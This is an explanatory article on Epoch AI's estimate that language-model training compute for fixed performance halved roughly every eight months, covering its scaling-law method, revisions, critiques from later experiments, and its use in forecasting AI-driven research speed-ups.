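# Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, and its use in forecasting AI that improves AI

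## What is being measured, and why forecasters want the number

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, and the rest at MIT and Northeastern University. They posted the paper in March 2024 and revised it for that December's NeurIPS machine-learning conference, keeping the same central estimate but giving it a much wider margin of error.

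Algorithmic progress is the saving that comes from better methods and better data. It excludes gains from faster chips or from spending more on chips. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. It leaves out anything developers do to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools.

### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

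A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where *blue*, *green* and *clear* are plausible continuations and *refrigerator* is not. Researchers score a model by running it on an existing text and taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. A probability of one in four scores 1.39, and one in a hundred scores 4.61. The model's *loss* is the average of these scores over the whole text.

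*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same information on another scale. A model with a loss of 3.0 has a perplexity of about 20, meaning it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales. Scores are comparable only for the same text split into tokens in the same way, because different ways of splitting shift perplexity systematically, as Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

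The loss falls as three quantities grow: the number of parameters (N), which are the adjustable numbers inside the network; the number of tokens in the training data (D); and training compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. Compute follows roughly from the other two as C ≈ 6ND, because each token requires about six operations per parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur on the forward pass through the network, and about four occur on the backward pass, when the training procedure computes how to adjust each parameter.

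Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because even an ideal predictor can't fully predict text. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, D, and it shrinks as D grows. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data.

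Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants did not fit the published data, mainly because of rounding and an optimisation routine that had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, the formula gives the following losses for Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models that used about the same compute, and for one imaginary model.

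| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla with both doubled | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.064 | 0.058 | 1.94 |

The last row shows that quadrupling compute reduces loss by only about 0.03. Model size and training data can also substitute for each other only up to a point. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.89.

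Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate algorithmic progress. Chinchilla did better with roughly the same compute because Hoffmann and colleagues had learned to train a smaller model on much more text. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still includes the Chinchilla scaling law and the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but notes that developers often deliberately go well past that ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run.

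### Effective compute and halving times

Better algorithms and more training compute both lower a model's loss, so researchers express algorithmic progress as an equivalent increase in compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since a reference year. If 2023 methods need an eighth of the compute that 2021 methods needed to reach the same loss, then a 2023 training run of 10²⁴ operations has an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁴ operations relative to 2021.

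The *halving time* is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. It equals the doubling time of effective compute when only the algorithms improve. A halving time of T months means a gain of 2^(12/T) per year, so eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times per year. Forecasters mostly round this to 3. With an eight-month halving time, a tenfold gain takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months.

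Algorithmic progress is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, density grows 1.4 times a year and takes more than six and a half years to grow tenfold. The estimated algorithmic gain over two years is eightfold. The two gains multiply, and neither includes the effect of buying more chips.

As a result, a level of performance does not stay exclusive for long. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that each year more users can reach levels of AI performance that they could not reach before. At the eight-month rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's leading model in a little over two years if it had access to the improved methods.

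Using a single efficiency factor assumes, as a simplification, that a better method is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale, from a small academic model to the largest commercial one. For some methods the multiple clearly varies with scale, and the experiments that followed the 2024 paper mostly concern this variation.

### Two estimates from computer vision

Ho and colleagues took their question and method from work on image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared later networks with AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. They trained open-source versions of these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute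 than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months. Moore's law gave an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

The measurement is direct, but small choices about training change the result. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if the original training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the network makes at each step, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. They also had a few figures for machine translation, where the compute needed for a fixed score had fallen 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. This was an early hint that efficiency might be improving faster in language than in vision.

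Hernandez and Brown thought their headline number probably understated overall progress. Their method needs an old model that has already reached the target performance. AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and a comparison that starts from AlexNet doesn't count that advance.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) collected published results for more than a hundred image classifiers, without re-training any models. They estimated the compute behind each result and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, the amount of data and the year of publication. The year terms capture improvement that compute and data don't explain. They found that a year of progress raised accuracy about as much as multiplying compute by 2.5 would. The compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy therefore halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval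 from 4 to 25 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute much of the gap between the nine-month and 16-month estimates to the choice of target. Progress looks faster when the target is harder, because old methods can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute but might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one. When they computed halving times for different levels of accuracy, these ranged from 7.7 months at 60% to 0.7 months at 88%. Their other explanation is that re-run models benefit from modern software libraries, which hides some of the progress. This seems weaker, since both papers mainly count operations rather than hours, and a faster library mostly performs the same operations sooner.

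Fitting a curve makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Newer models have also tended to be bigger, so the data contain few cases in which methods improved while compute stayed the same, and the split between the two depends a good deal on the formula assumed. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to test for anything else. Re-running models largely avoids this problem, since the researcher decides what to hold fixed. But it costs money, so it covers few models, usually small ones, and some designs show their advantage only at a large scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a curve to published test results for language models.

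### From a past rate to a forecast

A base rate is how often or how fast something has happened in the past. Forecasters start from it and adjust for how the case they are forecasting differs. Lukas Finnveden, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy who was not involved in the 2024 study, told MIT CSAIL that the study's question mattered because the answer directly informs how fast to expect further progress.

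Many forecasters are most interested in AI that does AI research. Better software makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, on existing chips. That allows more automated research, which improves the software further. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, treats this software loop as the classic route to an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in AI capabilities driven by AI itself. A measure of software progress alone is useful because the loop doesn't need new hardware.

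AI shows signs of helping at the start of the loop. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running collection of its work, includes a July 2026 analysis of the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In a year, the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code had risen from about 2% to about 8%. This is far from automating research, and it doesn't show what would happen if someone automated it.

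The loop could speed up or slow down, outcomes that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) calls "foom" and "fizzle", using the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's names. In the simplest version, the outcome depends on how much a given increase in research effort improves software. New ideas usually get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. If each doubling of accumulated effort still yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, the automated researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and progress accelerates. If it yields less than one, each round of improvement is proportionally smaller than the one before.

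Forecasters therefore need to know how fast accumulated research effort grew, as well as the eight-month figure. That figure implies that software efficiency doubles three times in two years. If accumulated effort doubled twice in those two years, each doubling of effort produced one and a half doublings of efficiency, and the loop would accelerate. If effort doubled six times, each doubling produced only half a doubling of efficiency, and the loop would slow down.

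A steady trend can hide a growing research effort, as it did with Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the two-year doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Research effort is hard to measure. For most fields of software, Epoch AI had to count the people publishing relevant papers, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a forecaster's post, compares an algorithmic gain of three to four times a year with labour that had grown by the equivalent of 1.6 times a year and hardware that had grown by four times a year. If labour produced most of the gain, a large automated workforce could make a great deal of progress with a fixed amount of hardware, but if hardware produced most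 of it, a shortage of chips would soon limit that workforce.

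## The estimate from published test results, 2012–2023

### The data

Ho and colleagues gathered perplexity scores for more than 400 language models. They took most of the scores from around 200 papers by other researchers and tested another 25 models themselves. The scores are for three standard texts. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger vocabulary and training set. Penn Treebank is an older corpus, mostly newspaper text. Only Penn Treebank covers the whole period, since the WikiText sets date from 2016. Researchers reported results on all three for years, so recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, can be compared with transformers, the design that replaced them after 2017.

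Ho and colleagues could only use models with a known publication date, perplexity per token, number of parameters and training set size. About 231 models qualified. One paper had supplied 14 models, but the main analysis includes at most three from any paper. Variants of one design tend to perform similarly, so counting them all would make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also left out compressed models, models that look up stored text while predicting, and models that learned by imitating a larger one, because they expected these to scale differently.

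Most of the models are small. Of those whose training compute is known, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations. The top of that range is less than a fiftieth of what Chinchilla used.

### Adding time to the scaling law

The method follows Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image classifiers, but starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which loss depends on parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Ho and colleagues assume that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, and that this bonus grows exponentially with the calendar:

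N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives:

L = (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

The exponents α_param and β_data determine how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow, and the constants α_year and β_year determine how quickly it falls with time when size and data stay the same. The growth rates are the ratios g_N = α_year / α_param and g_D = β_year / β_data. A low exponent therefore produces a high rate of progress. If extra data lowers loss only slightly, for example, even a small yearly improvement lowers it as much as a lot of extra data would.

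Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss E to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it, so E no longer appears in the formula.

They tried 15 versions of the formula, each with six strengths of a penalty on large constants, for a total of about 90 specifications. Some versions gave each test text its own constants, some let progress act only on parameters or only on data, and some let the exponents change over time. They chose among the specifications using leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted the formula to every model except one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for each model.

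They chose model 7, in which A and B differ between test texts but the exponents and the rates of progress do not. It predicted the held-out results with an R² of about 0.91. Model 10, which has separate rates for each text, predicted slightly better, but model 7 is simpler and produces a single rate. The fits also suggest that something besides scale improved. Without any year terms, the average squared error on held-out models was about 0.063, against about 0.048 for model 7. A version in which progress acted only through the exponents did hardly better than one with no progress.

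### From the fitted constants to a halving time

Compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Expressed as halving times, this is:

T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^−1

The revised paper's constants work out as follows.

| | Year constant | Exponent | Growth rate per year |
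|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.001 | 0.083 | −0.01 |
| Data | 0.038 | 0.030 | 1.27 |
| Compute (sum) | | | 1.25 |

A continuous growth rate of 1.25 means that effective compute multiplies by e^1.25, or about 3.5, each year. The halving time is ln 2 / 1.25, which is 0.55 years or 6.6 months. The published figure of 6.1 months comes from bootstrapping. Ho and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of their dataset, refitted the formula to each one and took the median halving time, which can differ from the value calculated from a table of rounded constants. They also calculated how far a doubling of compute would lower the loss and then how long algorithmic progress would take to lower it by the same amount, which also gave 6.1 months.

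Almost all of the progress comes through the data term. Taken literally, the estimate implies that developers used parameters no better in 2023 than in 2012, but needed about 3.5 times less data each year for the same performance. The formula doesn't separate better algorithms from better text, and better text can matter a lot. In one re-creation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the data matched between three and four years of progress. They expect only a few models in their dataset to show such an effect, including GPT-2, whose training data left out Wikipedia.

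The estimated split of gains between parameters and data is unstable. Across the resamples, a higher α_year goes with a lower β_year, so their combined effect varies less than either alone. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho calls the finding that data dominates "pretty weak evidence". Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gains to parameters but changed the overall rate much less.

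### Two versions of the result

The paper's two versions give different central estimates and different intervals.

| Version | Estimate | Median halving time | Interval | Gain per year at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred model | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7× |
| March 2024 | Aggregate of several models | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9× |
| NeurIPS, December 2024 | Preferred model | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9× |
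| NeurIPS, December 2024 | Aggregate of several models | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 (90%) | 3.0× |

The "approximately 8 months" in the revised abstract therefore matches the aggregate and not the preferred model, which implies faster progress.

Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. First, they rechecked the dataset and corrected errors, which moved the estimates by less than the uncertainty they had already reported. Second, they changed how they combined specifications. In March they pooled the ten that scored best, several of which could be the same formula with a slightly different penalty. In the revision they used each formula once, with its best penalty, so the combined estimate reflects more of the disagreement between formulas.

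The switch from 95% to 90% intervals hides part of the widening. An appendix to the revised paper has what appear to be the 95% figures, roughly 2.5 to 15 months for the preferred model and 1 to 25 for the aggregate. (One sentence in the main text labels the aggregate's 1.7–22.5 as a 95% interval, but the abstract has it as 90%.)

The aggregate interval is equivalent to yearly gains of from about 1.4 times (the pace of Moore's law) to more than 130 times. The slow end is harder to dismiss than the fast end, which Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of.

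They also tested whether the rate of progress had changed, by fitting separate rates before and after a cut-off year and trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster in the later period for every cut-off year, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and had too little data to detect a mild one.

### How much came from scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, which corresponds to 14.4 halvings over nine years at a halving time of 7.5 months. The figure is an extrapolation and is very sensitive to the halving time. At 22.5 months, the slow end of the interval, the gain over the same nine years would be only a factor of 28.

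Over the same period the compute in training runs grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth. A chart in the revised paper shows compute growing 17 million-fold instead, which would raise physical compute's share to 62%.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in perplexity using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They start with an older model and switch its size, its data and the quality of its methods to those of a newer model, one at a time, recording how much the predicted perplexity falls at each step. The order affects the answer, so they average over all orders. In the selected results below, better use of data is the algorithmic part, and an LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

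| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 (2021) | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2021) | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

The researchers attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scale and 5–40% to algorithms across all the pairs they examined. They offer the shares for individual pairs only as illustrations, because each depends on a single set of fitted constants.

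The share due to algorithms shrinks in the later comparisons. This could mean that innovation slowed or that the transformer was a one-off. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that innovation continued at a steady rate and spending on compute outpaced it, because their estimated rate of innovation does not fall after 2018.

To measure the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion, and fitted it to 103 transformers and 127 other models. The reduction was 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly with compute in the fitted formula, this amounts to a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 times, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. A developer using the older designs would have needed about ten times the compute to do as well, which is nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate. In the March version, the gain was 7.2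 times. Some of the other formulas gave much larger values, and the result may also depend on how much text the models processed at once, which the study did not control for.

The revision lowered the estimated gain from Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data. The March paper gave a factor of two to four, while the revision gave 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

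### Separating better methods from greater scale

As with the image classifiers, scale and methods improved together, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how it could bias the estimate as well as make it less precise.

In the fitted formula, all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In practice, some laboratories are ahead of others, and laboratories decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the data, so the data exponent comes out too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If they train on less data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill simulated this with the real dataset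 sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and quality of methods gave an estimate of 16.5% a year, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The size of the error depends heavily on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill suspects that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the data exponent at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' March fit had 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the year constant divided by this exponent, an exponent nine times larger would make progress nine times slower, with a halving time of around six years instead of eight months. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass argument. In Epoch AI's 2026 article, Ho accepts that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". (Whitfill also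 found a bug in the paper's code, though fixing it barely changed the numbers.)

The ninefold figure is still hard to use as a correction, because the two exponents describe different quantities. The experimental one applies only to the part of the loss above the irreducible floor. Doubling Chinchilla's data would cut its data penalty by 22% but its whole loss by less than 1%. A formula with no floor has to fit the whole loss, so its exponent will tend to be lower even without selection bias, and so will its year constant. Dividing the year constant from one formula by the exponent from the other therefore combines values fitted to different quantities.

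Ho and colleagues had themselves noticed the gap between the exponents. They attributed it mainly to the range of compute in their data, over which quite different scaling laws have similar slopes. They gave little weight to the missing floor, because adding one left the exponents about the same and the halving time at 5.4 months (90% interval 2.4 to 10.8). But the floor they estimated for WikiText-103 was zero, which would make the text perfectly predictable in principle. For that text they had more or less refitted the original formula, so the check is weak evidence that the missing floor doesn't matter.

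### Repeated data and uneven tests

Many of the models trained on the same text several times. The main analysis sets D to the size of the dataset, so 6ND understates the compute those models used. Ho and colleagues also tried counting every token a model processed and, separately, counting repeated tokens at a discount. They either dropped models whose number of passes was unknown or assumed a single pass. The table shows the median halving time in months under each choice, with 95% intervals.

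| How they counted the data | March 2024 | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| All tokens, unknowns dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| All tokens, unknowns as one pass | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Discounted, unknowns dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Discounted, unknowns as one pass | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

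A negative halving time means that efficiency got worse, so one of the revised estimates is compatible with no progress. Ho and colleagues reply that counting every token equally makes little sense when some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes and the benefit drops off after about four. They also suspect that assuming a single pass was a poor guess. Both points are reasonable, and the discounted counts seem to give less erratic results. But the choice of how to count tokens changes the median by a factor of nearly two, and the check was less reassuring after they corrected the data.

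The tests also varied. Switching from whole words to pieces of words can alone cut an older network's perplexity by about 30%, and around 13% of the models had trained on the test text. The estimated halving time was 5.5 months after adjusting for vocabulary size, 5.7 months using only the models that had seen the benchmark's training text but not its test text, and 4.5 months using every model from each paper and allowing for the correlation between them. Ho and colleagues argue that changes in testing practice are unlikely to explain a 10% fall in perplexity every year. These reruns make it less likely that any one quirk of the data produced the result, but they use mostly the same data and the same basic formula, so an error in the formula would affect them all.

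It is harder to say whether longer context counts as algorithmic progress. Models began using more of the preceding text, which makes the next token easier to predict. From published relationships between context length and loss, Ho and colleagues calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They lean towards counting longer context as algorithmic progress, since new methods made it practical. But for a forecaster who wants to know how much less compute the same task needs, some of the gain may reflect an easier test, because the models had more text to predict from.

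### Looking for the gains directly

Ho and colleagues also used a simpler check that doesn't involve a scaling law. They picked a reference model, found later models with about the same loss, and tracked how much compute those models had used. In the revised paper, the halving time was 11.7 months for models matching Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and 16.6 months for those matching ALiBi, a later transformer variant. Those are gains of about 2 and 1.7 times a year. Both halving times fall inside the aggregate interval, as Ho and colleagues point out, but both are longer than any in the preferred model's 90% interval. The March version gave 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months for three reference models, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of reference model. Ho and colleagues don't rely on this method because of that dependence and because few later models have both a matching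 loss and a known compute.

The extrapolated gain is 22,000 times, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000. Ho and colleagues say this is to be expected, because such a pair would exist only if an early researcher had used an enormous amount of compute on an inefficient method. They still see it as a reason for caution in extending the trend over many years. Some innovations help only large models, and some older designs are more efficient than transformers at small scale, so a small model with every modern improvement might fall far short of a gain of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual innovations and added others from the literature. Together, these accounted for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

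## Checks by experiment and by later models

Researchers can also check the eight-month figure by training old and new designs themselves. The newest such experiment, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), found much slower progress, with a gain of 1.57 times a year between 2019 and 2025 against roughly 3 times a year in the 2024 study. But Patel and Han trained small models, and an earlier experiment at MIT suggests that most of the gains do not appear in small models.

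### Old and new designs side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which first appeared in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older versions, usually one at a time. They tested activation functions (the non-linear step inside each layer), ways of encoding word order, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), learning-rate schedules and optimisers. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. The ratio of the compute needed by two versions is the compute-equivalent gain.

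Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: an LSTM, a "retro" transformer without the main refinements made since 2017, and a modern transformer. For each design, the loss above an irreducible floor fell as a power of compute. The exponents were 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so the later refinements act almost like a fixed multiplier on compute. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, so it falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times the transformer's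 compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these trends to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of 77.

They estimated the gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing without training any models. They assumed that developers had previously followed a 2020 OpenAI rule, which put most additional compute into larger models, and used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate how much compute this wasted. The waste grows with scale over the relevant range. But many developers may not have followed the rule. The revised 2024 study also put the gain at only 1.6 times, even for a much larger model.

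For 2023 they assumed a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations. Because gains multiply, they divided up the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, and both depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over a decade.

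The 88% is a share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. They left out better data and better tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens) because they considered the published estimates, up to 3 times for data and 1.68 times for tokenisers, too uncertain. Including both at those values would lower the share to about 74%. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, offers a correction that would raise it. The "everything else" row includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, at a fixed gain of 2 times. Tillman cites two studies in which that gain grew with compute, reaching 7 times at 10²² operations in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ in the other.

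### How compute can look like time

Scale dependence matters for the 2024 estimate because compute increased over time. Suppose a new design replaces an old one in year 0 and nobody invents anything afterwards. The new design is 60 times as efficient at that year's compute, and its advantage grows with the cube root of compute, which is close to what the measured exponents imply. Suppose also that developers multiply compute by 4.1 each year, the historical rate for notable models.

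| Year | Compute, relative to year 0 | Gain over the old design | Gain over the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 3 | 69 | 246 | 1 |
| 6 | 4,750 | 1,009 | 1 |

Efficiency rises by a factor of 1.6 a year when measured against the old design, a halving time of about 18 months, but does not rise at all when measured against the new one. The 2024 formula uses the same exponents for old and new designs, so the widening gap between them can be counted in the terms for the calendar year. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own curves, in which one sequence of models improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM and not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

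The 2024 data don't clearly support this account, since letting progress act only through the exponents barely improved the fit. But the data may have been too noisy to show a change in slope.

A weakness of the experimental case is how far it extrapolates. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 extends the fitted lines by a factor of around 65,000. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. The LSTM's exponent could also be wrong because few people have worked out how to scale LSTMs well. Dropout is a standard technique against overfitting, but turning it off cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5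 to 5.9. Other settings might help larger LSTMs more.

The reconstruction explains less of the 2024 estimate than it seems to, even if its figures are accepted. Its gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023 is equivalent to 2.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare this gain with the 2024 study's figure of 22,000 and report a remaining gap of 6.5 times, but the 22,000 covers only 2014 to 2023. An eight-month halving time over the full eleven years gives about 93,000, which is nearly 28 times the reconstructed gain.

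### Better data or better algorithms

Better data could fill some of that gap. Patel and Han tested this by combining model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2 and the newest was OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Their text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier picked out as useful. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of by loss.

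At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying them gives 44, but the measured joint rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. The two gains in compute saved therefore seem to overlap a good deal, as they did in the MIT experiment. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, which is a different measure from compute saved.

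The two experiments are compatible. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is already a transformer, so they could not observe the largest gain in the MIT reconstruction, which came from the switch to transformers. They measured a 3.7-fold gain from six years of later refinements, which also fits the MIT finding that such refinements add little.

Data may matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it can store little, while a large one can learn from mediocre text and may lose more from repeating a small, clean collection. Tillman cites a study in which the benefit of filtering disappeared with enough compute. The measured effect of data also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably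 because little of that material helps with general multiple-choice questions.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge argues more broadly that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain, since most of it comes from better data. In Epoch AI's 2026 review, Ho finds this at least partly convincing. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, it would have grown by a factor of about a million in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to attribute to their fairly similar designs. Ho also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can. But Ho doubts that data accounts for everything, because some of the studies that found very fast rates tried to exclude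 models trained on other models' output.

### Rates from newer models

Most of those fast rates come from benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark is rarely useful for long, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The paper assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits an S-shaped curve in which a model scores 50% when C equals D. This places models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

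To turn capability into efficiency, they assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k within families of models that shared a training recipe, and then tracked how b rose among the leading models. On average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

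The result depends heavily on k, which could be estimated from only twelve models in three families of Meta's Llama. The first two families imply rates of 5× and 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1× to 50× a year. The method avoids the 2024 study's problem of separating compute from time, but only by relying on those few families. It also assumes that k never changes, which rules out scale dependence.

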